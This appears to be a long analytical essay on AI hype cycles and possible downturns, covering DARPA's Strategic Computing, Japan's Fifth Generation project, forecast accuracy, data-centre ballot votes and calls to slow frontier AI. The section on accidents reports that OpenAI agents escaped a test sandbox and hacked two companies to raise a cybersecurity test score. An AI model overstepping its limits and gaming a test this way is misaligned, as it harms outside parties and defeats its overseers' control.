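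Minsky also said later that in 1970 he had shared John McCarthy's view that intelligent machines were between four and four hundred years away. This is harder to accept, because Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying so before 1981, and Minsky's own published prediction from 1967 was much bolder. Darrach's article is poor evidence of what Minsky promised, but millions of people read it, so it may have shaped what the public thought he had promised.

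Most researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, while 42% thought it would take more than fifty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus largely right, for roughly the right reasons, and notes that AI researchers barely responded to him.

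By the mid-1970s most of the field had learned to avoid such predictions. One search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computer power. The hype of the 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems, and the promises that mattered were narrower and tied to budgets. So the failure of the early grand predictions can't explain why that boom ended.

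### Strategic Computing

*Strategic Computing* (1983), DARPA's plan for its largest AI programme, put the cost at about $600 million for the first five years. The agency wanted to develop machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and to prove them in a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for combat pilots and a program to help a naval commander manage a battle.

The plan described a scout vehicle that could travel up to 50 km cross-country at up to 60 km/h, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. Its navigation system would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 rules a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million.

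The computers for the vision system therefore had to become between 250 and 3,300 times as fast. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, that takes about 12 to 18 years, or until some time between 1995 and 2001. The machines also had to fit in a vehicle and use less than a kilowatt, which DARPA estimated would require cutting weight, space and power by a factor of ten to ten thousand. The agency hoped to beat the trend with parallel computers, which use many processors at once. But even if every AI method in the plan had worked, the hardware was far from ready.

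Matthew Turk and colleagues, who built the vehicle's vision system, reported in *VITS* (1988) that the vehicle had followed a paved road for up to 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h. DARPA had abandoned the project at the end of 1987. In 2005, more than twenty years after the promise, five vehicles finished DARPA's 212 km desert race, and the winner averaged about 31 km/h. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the programme's history, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature, and the figures in the plan support this.

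The failure of the vehicle did not end the programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the programme between 1983 and 1993, almost exactly the billion dollars it had committed. It closed on 30 June 1993, when "only the accountants noticed". DARPA funded their history but withdrew the money before they finished, which makes them more independent than most official historians. It also never gave them full access to its records, so files they did not see could still change the story.

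Roland and Shiman mostly blame poor coordination. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, who ran DARPA and had to persuade Congress, wanted scheduled demonstrations. Both men left in 1985 without settling this. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme over the decade, and budget crises in 1986 and 1987 took up much of one director's time. The components never came together into a working whole. One of Carnegie Mellon's later self-driving vehicles drove on the road with an ordinary Sun-type laptop that the programme had not developed.

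Broken promises did affect which research got funded. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987, had little patience with expert systems that showed few signs of reaching their goals, and favoured parallel computers. The programme, which began with promises of machine intelligence, ended up supporting high-performance computing. DARPA kept spending on computing, but AI researchers lost funding because the agency had found something that was working better.

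### Japan's Fifth Generation

The American programme was partly a response to a Japanese one. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, three-phase plan to build new kinds of computers and AI software for the 1990s. One of its main aims was machine translation. Garvey gives the budget as $500 million and notes that the plan included no commercial products.

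Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who had done most to promote expert systems, praised the project as a guest speaker at its launch. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. In a 1983 book written with Pamela McCorduck, he argued that Japan could dominate the world's computer industry and that the United States needed its own national project. Garvey argues that this threat persuaded governments to pay for AI research, just as a promise would have.

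Japan's project ran for its full ten years. It produced several parallel computers, the largest with 512 processors, designed to draw conclusions from facts and rules written as formal logic. Few companies wanted them. Like Lisp machines, they were specialised computers competing with ordinary ones that improved every year. In June 1992 Andrew Pollack reported in the New York Times that Japan had spent more than $400 million and was offering the software free to anyone.

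American computer scientists called this a failure. By the standard of 1981 they were right, but the government kept its funding promise and started another ten-year computing programme as the first one ended. The Western projects that Feigenbaum's warnings helped launch did not face the same criticism. Garvey quotes someone at a Strategic Computing conference who already considered the programme a success because "we've got the money".

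### The 1984 panel

Some researchers saw the risk in advance. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel whose transcript was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case for five years ahead, which some people were already calling the "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely to happen, "nor even a milder version of it".

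| Drew McDermott's scenario for about 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because self-driving vehicles fail | DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 but ran the programme until 1993 |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere and Japan's government leaves computing at once | The project found few users, but the government finished it and started another |
| Every start-up fails, and companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest | Most Lisp machine makers had failed or withdrawn by 1991, including Texas Instruments, but some software companies survived on consulting |
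| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | US federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988; grants and investment became scarce later |
| Researchers rename their projects | Many did |

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as McDermott had described. The general direction did match McDermott's scenario, but the collapse took longer than five years and was less complete, and the government programmes that closed first in the scenario were among the last to close.

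Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought the press hardly mattered and the danger came from big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had read a book or two. He predicted that when the groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior officials in the Defense Department, and research would suffer too. He was right to worry about the companies, since untrained staff were a large part of why they gave up expert systems. There is less evidence that company presidents complained to the Defense Department and that this hurt research. Schank also complained that a DARPA official had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on, because so many had gone to companies.

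Ron Ohlander, who managed AI programmes at DARPA, expected a shakeout among the makers of machines and expert systems, but he expected government money to continue. Both predictions held for the next four years.

John McDermott, who wrote Digital's XCON, doubted the panel's premise. He argued that people might overrate what AI can do, how easy it is to build, how often projects succeed or how few mistakes a finished system makes, but that they would learn from the disappointment and carry on as long as some systems were useful. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than XCON, John McDermott named several but admitted that he didn't know how much money they saved or how regularly people used them. He could therefore vouch for very few of the useful systems his argument depended on.

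### Is a missed promise enough?

The cases can be sorted by whether a promise came true and what then happened to the money.

| | Money fell | Money continued or returned |
|---|---|---|
| **Promise missed** | Expert systems within Strategic Computing | ARPA's AI laboratories after Simon and Newell's 1967 deadline for chess |
| **Promise met, or nearly** | Speech Understanding Research, which DARPA ended in 1976 | Relational databases and computer graphics |

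Every box has an example, so missing a promise was neither enough to cause a cut nor necessary for one. The chess deadline passed while ARPA was spending generously on AI. When DARPA became stricter in the 1970s, Congress's new rules on military relevance were a major reason. Haigh also notes that researchers in graphics, databases and other parts of computing made overoptimistic predictions in the same years, and eventually met and surpassed them, but those delays are not remembered as a scandal. At the 1984 panel, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State made a similar point about biotechnology, whose companies had attracted incredible claims and had not gone bust.

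Whether a customer should keep a product depends on how useful it is and what else the money could buy, even if the seller exaggerated. Suppose a company expects a program to save $10 million a year, and it saves $4 million and costs $1 million to run. The seller has broken a promise, but the company is $3 million better off each year and should keep the program. If it saves only $500,000, the company should drop it, and would have done so even if the seller had promised nothing. The promise mainly affects how much money comes in early, how quickly it comes and when somebody checks the results.

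Overpromising can still make a downturn worse, because it brings in money that a field can't yet use well. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that researchers whose first proposals had been too optimistic felt they couldn't promise less in their next ones, so they promised more. Each round of funding then started from a less realistic target.

Self-driving cars are a recent example. In 2016 Ford promised to offer a car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021, but in 2022 it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing their self-driving system. Investment in self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, all in 2025 dollars. These figures come from *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies by the Chinese WeChat publication 动察Beating, republished by the news site Huxiu.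 Investment recovered once Waymo had a working service. Waymo has received 68% of the investment since 2024, so most of the companies that had made the promises benefited little from the recovery.

### The Chinese study of 239 promises

动察Beating also collected 239 public predictions and promises about AI that named a target year. It reported that people had kept about 10% of them on time, but it gives an outcome for only 124 of the 239.

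| Outcome | Number | Share of the 124 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 | 10% |
| Kept late | 5 | 4% |
| Partly kept | 17 | 14% |
| Not kept so far | 89 | 72% |

It doesn't explain why it leaves out the other 115. Many were probably not yet due, and leaving those out would be correct, but readers can't check this. It also doesn't say how the researchers found the promises or decided which were partly kept. The search method matters because looking for famous predictions will turn up many famous failures.

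The sample is also lopsided. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about Tesla's cars and robots. He kept five on time, and everyone else kept eight. Everyone else's rate was 17% (8 of 46) if all of Musk's promises were among the 124, and nearer 7% if few were. Self-driving accounts for 95 of the promises but only six of the ones that were kept.

The study reports that the typical unkept promise has now been outstanding for 3.7 times as long as its maker allowed, and suggests that a three-year promise in AI may take ten years or more. But this ratio rises every year for any unkept promise, and it rises fastest for the shortest ones. A 2019 promise of a robot within a year now has a ratio of seven, which doesn't indicate when the robot will arrive. The five promises that people kept late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as they had said, but five cases are too few to establish a rule.

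The study is good evidence that predicted dates for self-driving cars, and Musk's in particular, are usually far too early. It is much weaker evidence about the companies that develop language models.

### Studies of forecasts

Systematic studies of older forecasts face similar problems. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts were often too vague to judge, and that the information needed to judge them could be hard to find. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Muehlhauser's 2016 review of 65 such forecasts found that 46 came from three groups: a few AI pioneers, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. The apparent habit of predicting human-level AI "in about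 twenty years" may therefore reflect those groups more than AI research as a whole.

Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to score, and they no longer err in one direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares dates from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers with what happened. The researchers expected that by 2026 AI would write simple sorting programs in Python, which it did in 2021, and give good answers to questions with no definite right answer, which it did in 2022. But they also expected AI to beat the best Angry Birds players by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, and neither had happened at the time of the comparison.

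In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. They expected the best model to solve about 13% in June 2022 and 52% in 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Errors were more balanced on the forecasting site Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 questions that found only weak evidence that forecasters expected progress to be too fast. Adding years to every AI forecast would be a mistake, because experts have recently been too pessimistic about language, programming and mathematics, although they have been too optimistic about machines that handle objects.

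### Promises from 2023 to 2025

The claims below are well known, and each named a date that has now arrived or nearly arrived. They are not a random sample, so the proportion that came true means little, but the individual outcomes are still useful to know.

| Claim | When | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematician Terence Tao: AI of 2026 will be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" and in many other fields | June 2023 | Met in mathematics; less clear elsewhere |
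| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | March 2024 | Missed |
| OpenAI's Sam Altman: in 2025 the first AI agents may join the workforce and materially change companies' output | January 2025 | Agents arrived, but a year later most executives still saw no effect on productivity |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind: drugs that its sister company designed with AI will, he hopes, be in clinical trials by the end of 2025 | January 2025 | Missed; the company moved the date to the end of 2026 |
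| Anthropic's Dario Amodei: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | March 2025 | Missed for the industry as a whole; AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories |
| Altman: 2026 will probably bring systems that can work out new insights | June 2025 | Met |
| Musk: Tesla's driverless taxis will serve about half the US population by the end of 2025 | July 2025 | Missed; they were in two metropolitan areas |

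The predictions that came true are about mathematics and code, where a computer can check the result. Even there, Amodei's claim about code came true later than he predicted, first at the companies that make the models, and it still hasn't come true for code in general. Hedges such as "may" and "hopes" also protect speakers by making their predictions hard to prove false, but investors tend to remember the date and forget the hedge.

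AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records put it at 2.3% on average, and specialists at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the 2016 survey, the typical researcher expected AI to prove theorems good enough for the top journals around 2060. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

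More detailed forecasts have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, later estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. Their error was much smaller than Simon's, and they made the estimate before the sharp improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026.

One broken promise concerned safety. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. Methods for controlling AI are still imperfect, and the deadline is July 2027. OpenAI has since raised far more money, so investors evidently did not leave over this.

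### Whose expectations matter

AI companies still expect much more of AI than the public does. Anthropic polled its staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The staff who chose to answer may have been the most enthusiastic about AI. People who work at an AI company also have reasons to believe in it, but they see new models before anyone else.

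Public disappointment is an unlikely cause of a downturn. Most of the public expects little of AI, so they will be surprised only if the staff are right, and they don't finance data centres. Investors and lenders do, and they have relied on the companies' revenue forecasts. Tesla became the world's most valuable car maker while Musk was missing dates for driverless cars, but AI shares fell this month on reports that OpenAI was behind its revenue target.

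## Could public opposition or deliberate restraint slow AI?

Public opposition and deliberate restraint could both slow AI, but the steps voters and companies have taken so far would probably delay it by weeks or months. Earlier downturns began when funders or customers decided that AI did too little for the money, whereas the opposition in 2026 comes from people who think AI works. Voters object to the effect of data centres on their electricity bills and towns, and some of the people who build AI models think the models are improving too fast to control. Better models would not resolve either complaint and might make both worse.

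AI's history has only a partial precedent for a slowdown caused by public opposition or deliberate restraint. This is the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted military research funding for reasons unrelated to the results of the research. Nuclear power and genetic engineering are better guides, because they frightened people even though they worked.

### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The other votes were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters opposed the data centres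 and that citizens, not elected officials, started more than half of the measures.

Electricity bills were the most common complaint. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida told Mahoney that people brought up bills and data centres almost every time. Opponents also object to water use and air pollution, and say that developers prefer to build in poor and mainly Black areas. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control to the list.

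The 77% is a poor guide to national opinion because towns are most likely to hold votes where a project has already angered people. Some results also have little legal force. Mahoney writes that voters either banned construction or halted every planned project, but Redbud Consulting's tracker of the measures, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), also counts limits on megawatts, zoning votes on single sites and advisory questions.

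### What Congress and the states could do

The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. In July, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that the push for a data-centre moratorium was "going mainstream" in the party. A national moratorium would still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and then President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The White House has so far preferred voluntary agreements with AI companies, so a national moratorium before 2029 is unlikely.

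Congress has easier options. It can attach conditions to spending and defence bills that the president needs, and it can question executives under oath. It can also leave the states free to act by not passing the override of state AI laws that the industry's allies have wanted since 2025.

State governments matter more, because they control permits, grid connections and many of the tax breaks. Texas is the most important case. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. In August, BloombergNEF analysts estimated that a pause in Texas put 20% of planned American data centres at risk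 of delay, and they expected the risk to grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*). One state government can therefore delay data centres about as much as all the November ballot measures together, and probably more.

### When a ban would start to reduce compute

A large data centre usually takes about two years to build once it has permits and power, so a town that bans one now barely reduces the supply of compute in 2027. Any larger effect would come later. Reuters reported a UBS estimate that construction pauses threaten about 30% of American data-centre additions in 2028. That figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a threatened project may open late or somewhere else. In August, UBS had thought construction was unlikely to stop, though it expected residents and state governments to force developers to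 change how they build, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026).

If the United States added 30% fewer AI chips than expected in 2028, and nobody else bought those chips, the world would reach the computing power expected for the end of that year about eight weeks late. This rough calculation assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in 2028, as it has recently, and that 72% of the new chips would go to the United States. The loss would reduce that growth to about 2.25-fold. Three such years in a row would cause a delay of more than five months.

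The actual delay would probably be shorter, because developers can move. The United States has more than 19,000 municipal governments, and about 40 of them voted in November. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) found that hyperscalers were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in late October despite state restrictions. Developers can also build abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, though such projects need American permission to import the chips.

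Moving a data centre project takes time, since the developer has to find land and arrange electricity again, and good sites with spare power are scarce. Companies in a hurry can take shortcuts that create more opponents. Elon Musk's xAI said that it set up its first data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, using an empty factory and gas turbines. Mahoney traces much of the current opposition to the fight over pollution from that site.

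If construction were limited, builders and neoclouds that had borrowed for unbuilt sites would lose money, and fear of this contributed to the fall in AI shares two days after the election. But owners of finished data centres could charge more, because compute would be scarcer. The limits would also make it harder for the industry to build more than its customers will pay for, which was the main danger in the break-even calculation.

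### Employees and executives ask for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a call for restraint, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

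Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked for help preparing to slow AI if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. The list has since grown to 1,386 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI.

Executives went further in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and the main laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that by 2 December there was still no new law or real enforcement. It also reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no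 longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a federal law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of ability) or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
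- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test frontier models, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.
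- The government could hold back models that crossed set levels of ability until safety and security had improved to match.

The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the result. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that states could pass stricter laws, and that companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

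### How much Anthropic's delay is worth

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. It had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

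Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled how much these measures would delay the most powerful systems, and Lifland (2026) gives its median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Restriction | Median delay |
|---|---|
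| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and about 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to the first, and 3.5–5 months to the second |

The postponement has so little effect because other research continues. Staff can spend the six weeks improving methods and running experiments, and the January training run will benefit from what they learn. A wait slows the use of AI to improve AI and applies again to each new model, which is probably why the later milestone slips further.

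These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that companies adopt that wait in January 2027 and apply it to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The group expected faster progress in 2025 than occurred, so its model may overstate how soon AI research speeds itself up. Even so, Anthropic's delay affected its position against rivals much more than it affected the arrival date of dangerous AI. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but an error of several weeks would be surprising while research continues.

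Critics who want a stronger slowdown make a similar point about the 14-day wait. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

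### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of audits and risk assessments, while the many firms that make small custom models can't.

Whether a law would affect small custom models depends on how it defines a frontier model. Amodei's proposals concern frontier companies, so a well-drafted law would exempt most small custom models, but a badly drafted one could cover them. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. If lawmakers accepted that argument and widened the rules, the objection about costs would become much stronger.

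The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic has some of the strongest models, so a rule against using a new model for research would hold it back more than it would a company with weaker ones. But rules that slow everyone equally also help the leaders stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when his company is winning. That objection supports a law written by someone else, whereas Sacks's is closer to opposing any law.

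Competition from China is the more serious practical problem. The analyst Dan Ives responded to the September essay by saying that China was not slowing down. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Z.AI, a leading Chinese laboratory, had just raised another $5 billion. Amodei himself calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, including chip export controls.

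Lifland disagrees about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research now to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two governments have taken a small step toward an agreement by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

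The disagreement matters less for a slowdown of two or three months than for a pause of several years. A short American slowdown would probably leave the United States ahead, particularly since some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones and would have less to copy. A long pause would need China's agreement, and so far neither government has proposed a joint pause.

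### What an accident could do

One incident has already made a leading AI company pause training. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter appeared a week later, though its organisers may have begun work on it earlier. Investors did not leave, as Anthropic's record share sale in November showed.

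Nuclear power shows what a worse accident might do. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody died, and studies found no clear health effects among people nearby. The federal regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades.

Orders had collapsed before the accident, however. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. The accident led to stricter safety rules and further delays, but reactors were already a poor investment. American reactors still produced more than twice as much electricity in 1990 as in 1979, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had started building.

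The accident at Fukushima in Japan on 11 March 2011 had quicker and more varied effects. Japan's 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity, but by May 2012 none was running, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025. Germany closed eight reactors within months and the last three in April 2023. China stopped approving new reactors but resumed in October 2012, and went from 13 working reactors at the time of the accident to more than 55.

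An AI accident could follow a similar pattern, with some countries stopping for good while others pause briefly and take the lead. The closer American parallel is 1979, because an accident would do the most damage if the industry were already short of money. If an AI system carried out a large attack or theft in 2027, while OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and neoclouds were struggling to borrow, lenders would have a reason to stop lending when companies most needed the money.

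Governments could also stop nuclear power quickly because each reactor needed a licence. No American agency licenses AI models, so after an accident officials would have to rely on emergency powers, lawsuits or the companies' cooperation. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block training. That would make a long halt after an accident easier, but it might also make an accident less likely.

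### A pause with the money still there

A pause is a deliberate slowdown in the development of AI capabilities. Laboratories keep their staff and budgets, and progress can resume when the restriction ends. In a winter, funding falls first, and then staff leave.

Genetic engineering is the best example of a pause that did not become a winter. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Public funding continued throughout. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work for several months because it was worried about a planned laboratory at Harvard. After a citizens' panel studied the research,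 the council allowed it in 1977 under local safety rules, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The United States approved the first genetically engineered drug, human insulin, in 1982.

The biologists could pause more easily than AI companies could. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and none owed lenders billions of dollars. AI companies would have to keep paying for data centres during a pause.

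Investors don't yet seem to treat restraint as a threat to the whole industry. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's first essay, an index of chip makers fell almost 6% in the morning, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. Roytburg quotes the analyst Gil Luria as saying that hyperscalers could stop building, keep earning from their existing data centres and end up with more cash, while Nvidia and CoreWeave would lose sales. High oil prices and interest rates, as well as the essay, affected shares that day. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

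A short pause in training might even help a company's finances, because chips that aren't training a new model can serve customers. Anthropic, for example, has been renting expensive short-term compute to meet demand.

A longer pause would be dangerous. In the earlier break-even calculation, OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue would be enough to cover the data centres of 2025 and 2026 in about 20 months if it grew by 20% a quarter. If a pause first kept revenue flat for a year, that would take about 32 months, by which time chips that last five years would be more than half worn out. Zero growth is a pessimistic assumption, because many firms have barely begun to use existing models. But a company that paused alone for a year could lose revenue, since rivals a few months behind would overtake it and take its customers.

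## How likely is a downturn, and what would it look like?

A full AI winter is the least likely kind of downturn, with perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of starting by the end of 2029. A steep fall in spending while models keep improving is much more likely, at about one in four. Published estimates run from 5% to 97%, mostly because forecasters are answering different questions. A cut in spending would slow AI less than it might seem, because companies would keep using the chips they already own and new ones would keep arriving.

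### Four outcomes

A downturn can affect share prices, spending, the technology or all three, and a forecast is of little use unless it specifies which. *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests treating a bubble as burst when shares in companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google have dropped by a set percentage for a set time. It also considers using data-centre investment or agreement among five leading newspapers as measures.

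The thresholds below use the Nasdaq Composite, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, and the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Outcome | Threshold | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market fall: share prices drop while spending continues | The Nasdaq stays at least 30% below its record for three months, and yearly capital spending falls by less than 25% | Nasdaq about 12% below its record |
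| Funding downturn with continued progress | Capital spending falls by at least 25% in a year, and the top score still rises by 3 points a year or more | Planned spending up by as much as 80% this year |
| Capability slowdown: progress stalls while spending holds up | The top score rises by less than 3 points a year for two years | Up 18 points since February |
| AI winter: money, interest and progress all fall | Spending stays at least 50% below its peak for three years, attendance at the main AI conferences drops by a third, and the top score stalls | No sign of it |

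These cut-offs are partly arbitrary. Before reasoning models appeared, the top score rose by about 6 points a year and few people called that a stall, so the threshold for a slowdown has to be well below 6.

Thresholds can also be too strict. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus, bet on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt pays $5,000 if there is no crash and wins $25,000 if there is one, so the bet favours Remmelt only if the chance of a crash is above one in six. A crash requires at least two of three things: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Remmelt will almost certainly lose, even though AI shares have fallen steeply, because the terms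 measure demand from customers and so far only investors have pulled back.

Senator sorts the endings of booms by what happens to the technology. In disillusionment, people realize their expectations were unrealistic, funders withdraw, companies close their pilot projects and researchers rename their work. In realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology can and can't do, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world.

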